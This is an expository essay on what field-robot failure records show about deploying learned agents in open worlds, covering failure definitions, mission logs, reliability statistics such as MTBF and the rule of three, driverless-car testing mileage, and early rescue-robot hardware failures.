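# What field robot failure records reveal about deploying agents in open worlds

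## Open worlds, field robots and the records they leave

A field robot is a mobile robot that works outside factories and laboratories, in places not designed for it. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Field Robotics* defines the field as covering mobile robots that must keep themselves safe and find their way while doing non-repetitive tasks in changing surroundings, on work sites and natural terrain. *Field Robots* (Thorpe and Durrant-Whyte, 2001) lists the typical places as under water, in mines, in forests, on farms and in the air. *Field robots*, a topic page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, says the discipline grew out of planetary rover programs and related work in the late 1980s and 1990s, and describes the robots as working in uncontrolled terrain and weather. Companies have since put robots on sidewalks and roads and in shops and homes, where the ground is easier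 but people are constantly in the way.

### The factory cell and the open world

Most industrial robots avoid these difficulties. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the abilities of autonomous robots task by task, gives the example of a fixed arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. The frame arrives in the same position each time and people stay out of reach, so the arm needs almost no information about its surroundings.

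A robot that crosses a shop to restock a shelf may encounter a stroller, a wet patch, a fallen display or a child who tries to climb on it. Its designers can prepare for all of these and will still have missed something. An open world is a setting whose objects, events and people the designers cannot list in advance. The shop is an open world, unlike the welding cell, though many workplaces lie in between. Warehouse robots pick thousands of types of object reliably, as Epoch AI notes, partly because the owner can design the building around them.

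Designers usually respond by defining an operating domain, the stated set of conditions (place, weather, speed, tasks) in which they intend the system to work. Regulators of driverless cars call this the "operational design domain". A delivery robot's operating domain might be dry sidewalks in one district at walking pace. This excludes snow and highways, but the robot can still encounter events on dry sidewalks that its designers did not list.

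Engineers wrote the control rules of older field robots largely by hand. Many newer robots run on a learned policy, a controller trained on data to map observations, such as camera images, to actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, describes the method behind the most impressive results so far, in which human operators demonstrate tasks like folding clothes or making coffee and a neural network learns to imitate them. Engineers therefore have no written rule for folding a shirt that they could check to see where it stops working. Agia reports that even the most capable of these policies remain sensitive to an object's shape and position, to lighting and to the wording of an instruction, and that designers may find the resulting failures difficult or impossible to anticipate.

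Two terms describe what goes wrong. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use, as when a policy trained in bright kitchens starts work in a dim one. The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. If a shop has a thousand kinds of odd event, and each happens once every five years, a robot there will meet about four a week. Agia argues that more training data will not remove the problem, because everyday places vary without limit and keep changing, so a deployed policy will sooner or later meet a situation it handles badly.

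The same vocabulary appears to apply to software agents, which have no bodies. A software agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using computer tools. It opens files, runs commands, reads the results and chooses what to do next. It also encounters websites, documents and people that its designers never listed.

### Faults, failure events and mission failures

People use "failure" for at least three different things, and mixing them causes much of the confusion about robot reliability. A fault is a defect in the system, such as a cracked seal or a wrong line of code, and it can have no effect for months. A failure event is any departure from the plan during operation, whether or not the robot completes the task. A mission failure is a deployment that did not achieve its main goal.

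The distinction between the last two comes from *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, in which Thierauf and Scheutz studied the dive reports of Sentry, a deep-sea survey robot that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution operates. On one dive, Sentry carried a methane sensor on its recovery hook, and the lopsided drag made the vehicle hard to control above 0.6 meters per second. It strayed far from its survey lines but still finished every planned altitude level and came back on time. The awkward mounting was the fault and the straying was the failure event, but the mission did not fail. A failure event can also happen when nothing is wrong with the machine, such as when a strong current pushes it off course or a planner enters the wrong survey points.

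How often Sentry fails depends on how failure is defined. Of its 445 dives, 192 (43%) had at least one failure event and 24 (about 5%) ended in an abort. Thierauf and Scheutz had two language models read the reports, and the models sometimes disagreed about whether a dive had failed. Whenever GPT-4o marked a dive as a failure and Claude Opus 4.7 did not, it was because Claude counted the dive as a success despite the problem in the report.

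An intervention is an unplanned action by a person to correct, restart or rescue the system. Interventions often turn what would have been a mission failure into a mere failure event, so it matters a lot whether anyone records them.

### What the records contain and what they omit

A failure record is any log, report or filing that documents what went wrong with a deployed system and when. Nearly all are kept for some purpose other than measuring reliability, and that purpose affects what they include.

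Operators' mission reports are the plainest kind of record. After each dive, the Sentry team fills in a template with launch coordinates, dive time and battery use, and adds a paragraph on what the dive was for, what happened and why it ended. The main strength of these reports is that they also cover uneventful dives, but they are weaker on causes. Thierauf and Scheutz point out that when a sensor keeps failing mid-dive, depth looks like the cause, but the real reason may be a setting that switches the sensor off after a certain time. Telling the two apart generally requires access to the running system, which a written report cannot provide. The reports also leave out near misses that nobody noticed.

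Researchers who take a robot into the field often keep much more detailed logs. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) uses the log of every mission to time each command from the safety operator, who follows a robot and can take over. The robots moved autonomously for more than 80% of the distance and 90% of the time. Most interventions lasted under 20 seconds or covered less than 5 meters. They clustered in certain parts of the missions, which an average over the whole forest hides.

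Some studies openly exclude operator help from their failure counts, so a reader who skips the definitions will misunderstand the results. In *WildOS* (2026), a study of a robot that searches for objects outdoors, the operator stepped in when the robot had stayed within a 10-meter radius and made no progress toward its goal for more than 60 seconds. The operator drove it about 5 meters along the branch it had failed to take, then handed control back. A run counted as failed only if the robot had not reached the goal within 1,200 seconds or the operator had to stop it to prevent a collision. No run failed by that standard. The criterion is reasonable for comparing navigation methods, but a robot working alone would not have had the operator's help.

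*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on 96 robots that practiced tasks together. It sorts 9,834 episodes into successes, failed trials and system errors, and separately lists 30 fault incidents on 22 of the robots. The log is unusually complete, but its gaps include the time spent resetting the scene between trials. A robot in somebody's kitchen will not have the scene reset for it.

The larger gap in research logs is abandoned projects. A team that gives up on a deployment after a bad month usually has no paper to write, so the published logs, however detailed, probably look better than a record of every attempt would.

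Competitions offer a partial remedy, because the robots have to perform on a fixed day in front of an audience. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by a US military research agency, robots attempted disaster-response tasks such as opening a door and turning a valve. After the 2015 finals, several teams wrote accounts of what had gone wrong. Teams can be frank in such accounts about operator mistakes and last-minute software changes that an outside observer would never learn of. But the writers are interested parties, only some teams choose to write, and the accounts cover a very short stretch of operation. The falls and restarts during the months of practice beforehand mostly go unpublished.

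Regulators can compel companies to report, which removes some of the self-selection. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes above certain thresholds of damage or injury if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. It does not cover near misses. Companies may also ask the agency to keep confidential three details that would help explain a crash: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain, and the narrative of the crash. Recall filings, in which a manufacturer describes a safety defect and its remedy, tend to explain more, but they cover only problems that led to a recall.

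Some crashes are never reported to NHTSA because the manufacturer doesn't learn of them. This happens mainly with driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, where the manufacturer may depend on the owner to get in touch. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* gives two examples from Ford. The company learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators called after a month. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit more data will therefore report more crashes, even if its cars are no less safe.

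The same database also includes many records that are unsuitable for comparing driverless cars with human drivers. For such a comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) discarded 25% of the unique records it examined because the incident had not happened on a public road, a person had been driving, or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remainder, which it judged less severe than the crashes people typically report to the police. About one record in six remained.

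Regulators can also change what they count. California long required companies testing driverless cars to report every "disengagement", meaning any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has now dropped that requirement. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports gave no meaningful safety insight, and companies must instead report cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably. Industry had asked for the change, and there is a fair argument for it, because a cautious test driver used to make a car look bad. But the new count may omit cases where a driver takes over on a hunch and is right.

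Company statements are the most abundant source and the hardest to use. Epoch AI observes that demonstration videos are mostly short and heavily edited, and rarely show a robot coping with a new place or new objects. A video from the company Figure of a humanoid sorting packages was notable because it ran for an hour uncut. Even good commercial evidence can be thin. Epoch AI estimates, based on interviews with roboticists, that robots in some warehouse deployments are over 99% reliable, "possibly 99.9%". For a robot that handles 10,000 boxes a day, that range means 10 to 100 daily failures.

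Companies disclose especially little about human help. When a driverless car cannot proceed or cannot determine how to, it can request help from a remote worker, who usually answers a question or approves a maneuver rather than steering. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often this happens. All seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report is written from a critic's perspective, but the refusals are a matter of fact, and they leave outsiders unable to tell whether a car needs help once a month or every hour.

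### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose one delivery robot has ten failures on record and another has twenty. If the first ran for 100 hours and the second for 1,000, the second failed one-fifth as often per hour, despite its higher count. Calculating a failure rate requires both the count and the exposure, which is the number of hours, miles or trials during which a failure could have happened.

Failure records often omit exposure, or how much the robots operated. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so its crash counts cannot be used to rank companies. IIHS has asked the agency to collect monthly mileage by location. The rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require data on vehicle miles traveled, system failures, hard braking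 and vehicles that get stuck.

*Embodied First Exam* (2026), a study of AI agents on robot tasks, sorts 4,772 failures by type and cause, and cautions that the resulting shares are not failure rates. In one of its test suites, the most common problem among the failures was losing hold of the object. An engineer can use that to decide what to work on first, but a customer can't use it to tell how often the robot drops things, because the shares leave out successful attempts.

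Even when records include exposure, the resulting rate depends on the unit chosen. Based on the same logs, the forest robots were autonomous for 80% of the distance or 90% of the time. A fleet average also may not describe any individual robot well. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, two of the robots succeeded in most of their episodes, while another two failed in most of theirs.

These records are the available evidence of what will happen when learned agents, in robots or in software, get open-ended work. Most of these agents have done such work only for a short time, while field robot failures have been documented for three decades. It is an open question whether the older records can help predict how often a learned agent will depart from its plan over months of use, what will cause it to do so, and how often a person will have to step in. For software agents, we first need to know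 whether the problems of machines with motors and batteries also apply to programs without them.

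## How failure rates are measured and how much testing they need

Reliability engineering, which predicts how often machines break, is older than field robotics. But *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) noted that designers of mobile robots had made little use of its methods, and called the robots notoriously unreliable. In *Planning to Fail* (2009), Stancliff wrote that a few robots, such as NASA's planetary rovers, were very reliable and very expensive, while most others needed a team of graduate students or engineers to keep them working in the days before a short demonstration. Stancliff wanted designers to be able to aim for something in between, a robot just reliable enough for its job, which requires calculating the chance that it will finish.

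### Time between failures, survival and availability

The basic measure is mean time between failures (MTBF), which is the number of operating hours divided by the number of failures in those hours. A robot that ran for 80 hours and failed ten times has an MTBF of eight hours. Early rescue and military robots had MTBFs of the same order of magnitude.

Getting from an MTBF to the chance of finishing a mission takes an assumption about how failures spread over time. The simplest is a constant failure rate: the robot is equally likely to fail in any minute, whatever has happened before. With an MTBF of eight hours, or 480 minutes, the chance of failure in any one minute is 1 in 480. A two-hour mission is 120 such minutes in a row, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − 1/480)^120, or about 78%. If we cut the time into ever smaller slices, the expression becomes

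R(t) = exp(−t / MTBF)

where R(t) is the probability of running for a time t without a failure. For the two-hour mission it gives exp(−0.25), again about 78%. For an eight-hour mission it gives exp(−1), about 37%.

A robot with a constant failure rate and an MTBF of eight hours will fail before eight hours nearly two times in three, although people often assume it will last that long. Half of all runs will end by about five and a half hours. For a 95% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without a failure, the MTBF would have to be about 156 hours. Half-life models of software agents use the same exponential curve.

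Availability adds the time that repairs take. It is the share of time in which a system is fit for use:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean repair time)

If a robot that fails every eight hours takes half an hour to fix, its availability is 94%. If the repair takes eight hours because somebody has to drive out with a spare part, availability drops to 50%. Robots with the same availability can also have very different patterns of failure. A robot that fails every 8 hours and takes 2 to repair has an availability of 80%, and so does one that fails every 800 hours and takes 200. The first is a daily nuisance, while the second works for a month and is then out of service for over a week, which may be worse for a hospital that has come to depend on it.

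Assuming a constant failure rate is convenient but often wrong. New machines tend to fail from assembly defects and old ones from wear, and nearly any robot fails more often in hard conditions. Stancliff and colleagues therefore let the mean time to failure depend on where the robot is working. Suppose a robot has an MTBF of 20 hours on flat floors and 2 hours on rubble. A four-hour mission on flat floors succeeds about 82% of the time. If one of the four hours is on rubble, the exponent becomes 3/20 + 1/2 and the chance of success falls to 52%, a drop that could not be predicted from an MTBF measured only on flat floors.

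### Chains of steps

For many tasks, it makes more sense to measure failures per step than per hour. Suppose a robot needs 20 steps to make coffee and succeeds at each of them 96% of the time. If one failed step ends the task and steps fail independently, the robot will make coffee only about 44% of the time (0.96^20). To finish nine tasks in ten, it would need to succeed at about 99.5% of its steps.

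In theory, retries help a lot. If the robot notices each failed step and can retry it once with the same 96% chance of success, a step fails for good only 0.16% of the time (0.04 × 0.04), and the whole task succeeds about 97% of the time. But this assumes the second attempt is independent of the first, and often the cause of the first failure is still there.

STRANDS, a European project that put mobile robots to work in an office and a care facility, recorded how often the robots recovered from navigation failures. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) lists three classes of these failures, including getting stuck on carpet and having something press the bumper. When a robot got stuck on carpet, it tried to free itself by commanding more speed from its motors, which worked in 16 of 263 attempts. When something pressed its bumper, it asked people nearby to push it free,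 which worked in 177 of 325 attempts.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that when the success rates of the stages are multiplied, each rate should be the chance of completing that stage given that the robot has reached it. A laboratory might measure pouring with a cup that a researcher has placed neatly on the table. In the full task, the robot pours into a cup that it put down itself, perhaps at an angle, so the measured rate may be too high.

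Dependence between steps can also make the product too low. A robot might make coffee flawlessly in 96% of kitchens and fail at every step in the other 4%, which are too dark for its camera. Averaged over all kitchens, each step still succeeds 96% of the time, but the robot finishes 96% of its tasks rather than 44%. The per-step success rate is the same in both cases, so an engineer also has to check whether the failures occur in the same kitchens.

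The logs of the CoBots allow a rough check. These four wheeled robots escorted visitors and carried objects around university buildings, mostly at Carnegie Mellon, between 2011 and 2014. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports 3,199 deployments covering 1,006 km in about 1,280 hours. Operators had to correct a robot's estimate of its own position 222 times, or once every 5.8 hours of operation. These corrections occurred in 196 deployments, and the other 3,003 (94%) needed none.

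Twenty deployments had two or more of those corrections, and six of the 20 had three. If the corrections had occurred at random and all deployments had been alike, we would expect about seven deployments with two or more and almost certainly none with three. Deployments differed in length, which would explain some of the excess. Biswas and Veloso also suggest that one correction leads to the next because even the operator often finds it hard to enter the correct position once a robot is lost.

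They also found that more than 80% of the corrections came within the first half kilometer, which they attribute largely to operators who had entered a poor starting position. That may well be right, but the figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the average deployment was only about 0.3 km long, so most of the driving also took place within the first half kilometer.

### The definition of failure sets the number

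For the deep-sea robot Sentry, Thierauf and Scheutz sorted the 445 dives into three outcomes:

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issues before, during or after the dive | 253 | 56.9% |
| Deviation from the plan, mission completed | 168 | 37.8% |
| Mission failure, dive aborted midway | 24 | 5.4% |

The last two rows together make up the 43% of dives with a failure event. The dives total about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 km. Sentry had one aborted dive for every 225 hours and one dive with a failure event for every 28 hours. Either figure could correctly be quoted as its failure rate, depending on what counts as a failure, though the two differ by a factor of eight.

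Even the 28-hour figure is somewhat too high, because a dive with three separate problems counts only once. The survival formula can correct for this. The average dive lasted about 12 hours, and 57% of dives had no problems. If failures occurred at a constant rate, that share would imply an MTBF of about 21 hours. This estimate is rough because some of the problems arose before launch or after recovery.

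The way Thierauf and Scheutz classified the dives adds some uncertainty. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude, read the dive reports and answered a fixed list of questions about each. The questions included whether the mission had succeeded, what had caused any failure (hardware, software, environment or human error), and whether the effect was an abort, a deviation or a gradual degradation. The models fully agreed on 264 of 387 multi-step categorizations (68%), and the researchers resolved the other 123 by hand.

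Nobody had to review the cases in which the models agreed. Two models reading the same ambiguous paragraph can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and an engineer who was on the ship. The 43% also depends on how the researchers counted borderline dives. When Claude judged a dive successful despite some problem, they asked it whether the dive contained a deviation that somebody had corrected, and if it did, they counted the dive as a failure event. This fits their definition, but a stricter one would have produced a lower share. The abort figure is probably more reliable, since an operator is unlikely to leave an abort out of a report. Still, none of the three outcomes covers a dive that ran to its end but missed its scientific goal.

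The gap between definitions is even wider in STRANDS, where Hawes and colleagues used two measures. Total system lifetime is how long a robot stays available for autonomous operation. The count resets to zero if the robot cannot recover from a failure or if an expert has to intervene without the robot asking. A robot could score well by sitting still, so they added the autonomy percentage, which is the share of its permitted working time (usually office hours) that the robot spent performing tasks.

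The robots accumulated 104 days of lifetime over four deployments, drove 116 km and completed 8,444 tasks. In 2014 the team aimed for 15 days without a reset, but crashes and deadlocks in its own early software limited the longest run to about seven days. A year later, in an office of the security company G4S, it aimed for 30 days and reached 28 before the motors stopped responding to commands. A firmware update later fixed the problem. The autonomy percentage in that deployment was 51%, compared with 18% in the previous year's office deployment.

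The seven runs in the 2015 deployments lasted about 62 days in total. Two ended because of bugs in the team's own software and four because of faults in other software or hardware, such as USB drivers and power cables. The seventh ended when a decorator switched the robot off. Counting all seven endings as failures, the mean time between failures was about nine days.

But during those same 62 days the robots also recovered successfully from navigation failures 900 times. Hawes and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if no further failure followed within a minute or a meter. The robots averaged one recovered failure every hour and 40 minutes. These failures came more often during working hours, because the 62 days include nights spent on the charger. The robots' MTBF was therefore nine days if only failures that ended a run count, and less than two hours if recovered failures count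 too.

Many of those recoveries needed people. A pressed bumper cuts power to the wheels, so someone had to push the robot free in all 177 successful recoveries from that state. These pushes did not reset the clock, because the robot had asked for help and the helper did not have to be an expert. That rule is sensible for an office with people in it, but in an empty warehouse at night the robot might have stayed stuck until morning.

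The CoBot count is narrow in a different way, since it covers only corrections of the robot's position. The CoBots had no arms, so they were designed to ask passers-by for help with physical tasks and to email the researchers if nobody helped. One robot sent an email after waiting more than five minutes at the elevators. Another sent one because someone in a nearby office, annoyed by the noise, had blocked the corridor with cardboard boxes. The researchers then made the robots drive past that office more slowly to reduce the noise. Designers are unlikely to have anticipated this obstacle, and the intervention rate does not include the episode.

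All this means that comparisons between projects can easily mislead. The average STRANDS run lasted 58 hours and the average CoBot deployment 24 minutes, but the CoBots could not recharge themselves, and Hawes and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects had different goals. Gao and colleagues give a simpler example from manipulation, where a 90% success rate with retries is not equivalent to 90% on the first attempt.

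### What a run without failures can show

A robot that completes every test task has an observed failure rate of zero, but it may still fail. We can ask how high its true failure rate could be without making a perfect record very unlikely.

Let p be the chance of failure in each trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. We look for the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

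(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about three divided by the number of trials.

If a robot succeeds in all 20 of 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 15% by the rule of three (3 divided by the number of trials), or 13.9% by exact calculation. A robot that fails one task in eight would still get a perfect score in about 7% of such tests. After 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, the limit falls to 0.3%, which allows an average of up to three failures a day for a robot that does 1,000 tasks daily.

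The same rule works for hours. If a robot runs for T hours without failing, and its failure rate is constant, its MTBF is at least T/3 with 95% confidence. Showing an MTBF of at least 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 hours, and two raise it to about 6,300.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain that "95% confidence", in the classical sense, means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would have been at most 5%. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular robot's failure rate is within the limit, because that probability also depends on what we knew about the robot before the test.

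Robot researchers rarely run enough trials to support strong claims. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that manipulation evaluations usually have 10 to 60 trials. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands, 89 of which had an experiment on a real robot. Nineteen of those 89 papers don't give the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the most common is 10 and the median is 15. Ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a failure rate of 26%.

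Small samples are just as much of a problem when a robot fails some of the time. If one method succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and another in 10 of 20, the Wilson interval, a standard range for a success rate that Abuelsamen recommends, runs from about 48% to 85% for the first and from 30% to 70% for the second. The ranges overlap widely, and the 20-point difference is not statistically significant on a standard test. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task for drawing conclusions about single tasks. Even with 100 trials, the uncertainty near a 50% success rate is about 10 points either way.

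Trials also provide less evidence when they depend on each other. In the benchmark *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), simulated robots work through a series of industrial jobs without anyone resetting the scene, so each job starts from whatever state the previous one left behind. The paper therefore recommends treating a whole run as one observation or correcting for the dependence. If a run tends to go well or badly as a whole, a hundred jobs in each of ten runs are closer to ten independent trials than to 1,000. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would then be nearer to 26% than to 0.3%.

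### How far a car must drive to match human drivers

Under the rule of three, very rare failures require a great deal of testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organization RAND, applied the rule to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as an independent trial and asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a driverless fleet is no worse than human drivers.

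Three divided by 0.0000000109 is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report appeared, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo's driverless cars have now driven on the order of 275 million miles, but their software kept changing over those years.

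A single death would break the clean record, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the death rate of an imperfect fleet. The precision of such an estimate depends on the number of events, and only indirectly on the miles. Estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, events. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths. They also calculated that a fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

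| Miles needed, with 95% confidence, to… | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| show a rate no higher than this, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| measure this rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show a 20% improvement on this rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

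The amount of testing needed varies far more between the table's columns than between its rows. Crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, so measuring their rate takes about 1/170 as much testing. Companies can therefore assess crash rates long before they can assess death rates. But whether a car with fewer minor crashes will also kill fewer people can't be established from that mileage and has to be argued separately.

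The size of the improvement affects the required mileage even more. Demonstrating that the fleet is 5% safer, rather than 20%, would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock call even their own figures optimistic because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and it may keep falling while the driverless fleet is still collecting miles. Injuries and crashes pose a further problem because people do not report all of them to the police.

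Safety engineers still disagree about how to interpret the calculation. On a mailing list for the field, Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the paper dated and gave several reasons why a good result on such a test would not establish that a car is acceptably safe. Companies can choose a flattering human baseline, for example by comparing their cars on easy roads with human drivers on all roads. A good average can also hide negligent driving in particular situations, or a shift of risk from one group of people to another. Ladkin (2025) replied that neither the questions nor the calculations were outdated. Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, had reached a similar conclusion for aerospace systems almost 25 years before Kalra and Paddock.

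The two positions are compatible. Ladkin defends the result that driving alone cannot demonstrate such low death rates in any reasonable time. Koopman's objections concern what would follow if a company collected the required miles, and they imply that demonstrating such rates is even harder.

### Why an update or a new city weakens the evidence

Koopman's list begins with software updates, each of which potentially invalidates the experience collected before it. The derivation starts by assuming that every trial has the same failure probability p, and an update can change p. Zhao and colleagues note that this assumption may be acceptable for an unchanging vehicle in unchanging conditions. However, developers usually keep updating their cars while they test them. If a company retrains the software that recognizes pedestrians, the miles driven before the change are trials of a different system.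 Moving to a new city can also change p, even if the system stays the same, because p is an average over the mix of situations the car meets.

The CoBot logs include both kinds of change. In early 2014 the team switched to a new method for locating the robot, and the mean distance between position corrections rose from 4.8 to 8.1 km. The differences between floors of one building were larger. With the old method, the same robots and software covered 8.6 km between corrections on the sixth floor but 0.6 km on the fourth, where they saw mostly movable furniture that was not on their map. A team that had tested only on the sixth floor would have overestimated the distance between corrections on the fourth by a factor of about 14.

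That update was an improvement, and most updates are probably meant to be, so discarding all earlier evidence seems wasteful. Zhao and colleagues consider one argument for keeping it. Many driverless cars have a separate, simpler safety system that can, for example, stop the car. If this system catches nearly all dangerous errors, the overall failure rate might stay about the same when the learned software changes. They accept this only as a first approximation, because a retrained network makes different errors, and the safety system may not catch the new ones as well as the old. They consider a falling rate of human takeovers useful for planning, but they reject extrapolating it to support a safety claim.

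A more formal approach gives the old evidence partial credit. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines a car that has driven safely in a city in winter and now has to drive there in summer. The paper uses a cautious version of Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with test results. An assessor rarely has grounds for a complete prior, so the method requires only a few limited beliefs. It then calculates the least favorable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

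In one example, the assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the guaranteed confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. About 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would have had the same effect, so a winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth as much as a summer one.

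This is a lower bound, and a less cautious method would give the winter driving more credit. But the example is a favorable case, because the car, the software and the streets stay the same and the new conditions are easier than the old. A company that moves from a dry, sunny city to a snowy one could not assume that the new place is no worse. The example also excludes software updates, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave for future work. Most of the final confidence comes from the assessor's initial 80% belief, and if that was too high, a few hundred scenarios without failures will not correct it.

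Assessors of simple protection systems sometimes strengthen such a prior by arguing that the software may contain no faults at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out this argument for driverless cars, because their software relies on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task.

Since no feasible test can show in advance that a system fails rarely enough, some researchers limit how widely it is used while they gather evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. A company starts with a small deployment and claims only that the fleet will probably complete a limited period without a failure. If it does, that record supports a larger deployment or a longer period. This keeps the risk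 lowest at the start, when the company has the least evidence.

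## Hardware and software faults

Carlson and Murphy, at the University of South Florida, produced much of the early evidence on why field robots break down. Their 2003 paper, *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, covers two years of failures from 13 robots of seven models, made by three manufacturers. The robots ran for an average of 8 hours between failures and were available less than 50% of the time, which implies that each failure put a robot out of service for more than 8 hours on average.

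A year later the reliability figures looked better. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) covered three years of data on 15 robots and reported an MTBF of 24 hours. Availability was still only 54%, which implies about 20 hours out of service per failure, nearly as long as the robots worked between failures. Carlson and colleagues also warn that the times between failures and the repair times varied too widely for the averages to predict future failures. For example, one three-week wait for a part can raise the average repair time far above the typical one.

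In *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, Carlson and Murphy (2005) pooled ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), using other people's records as well as their own. The studies included 15 models used in search and rescue or by the military. One study covered the response to the World Trade Center attack, and another covered two years of regular use of 13 robots. A test office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base, ran the other eight as field tests. The mean time between failures (MTBF) was between 6 and 20 hours.

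In *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, a master's thesis on much of the same material, Carlson (2004) explains that this range depends on what counts as a failure. Operating time is also a problem. In the 1997 PANTHER study, for example, the machine failed 35 times in 32 days. If it ran seven hours a day, its mean time between failures (MTBF) would be about 6.4 hours.

In one of the studies that Carlson reviewed, 94% of failures stopped the robot from continuing its task until somebody repaired it. However, in two other studies, people could fix two-thirds of the failures in the field.

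### Robots in the rubble of the World Trade Center

*Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes the first known use of robots for urban search and rescue, during the World Trade Center response. Murphy led the South Florida team, which joined the search on September 12, 2001. Operators drove all the robots by remote control, so none of the problems came from autonomous software.

The team mostly used shoebox-sized tracked robots that got their power and commands through a cable. Their maker, Inuktun, had designed them to inspect air ducts and pipes. A larger wireless robot, the Solem, was built for bomb disposal. Between September 11 and 21, the robots searched eight voids in the rubble, averaging less than seven minutes in each.

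On the night of September 18, a crew spent 13 minutes of a 12-hour shift searching a void in the remains of Tower 2. The first robot they sent in failed, and so did its replacement. Two people then fetched a spare robot from the rescue teams' base, a convention center four miles away, and the crew used its parts to repair both machines. The robots normally stayed switched on while they waited for a call, so the mean time between failures that night was either about six minutes or about six hours, depending on whether waiting counts as operation.

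Several of the failures Murphy describes came from conditions the designers had not planned for. The fire in the basement kept the voids hot, and none of the robots was designed for temperatures higher than a person can tolerate. One robot lost a track, probably because the heat had softened the rubber and let it expand. The operators had to pull the robot out and suspend the search until a replacement track arrived. Another robot had an eighth-inch gap between its track and body that would have been harmless in an air duct, but a quarter-inch piece of metal jammed in it.

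A rubber track works only in some conditions, so distribution shift can affect hardware as well as learned software, where people usually discuss it. Among the common problems of the robots of the time, Carlson lists bodies and effectors (the parts with which a robot moves or acts on things) "designed and tested for a narrow range of environmental conditions." The reliability model of Stancliff and colleagues can allow for such limits because its failure rate depends on operating conditions.

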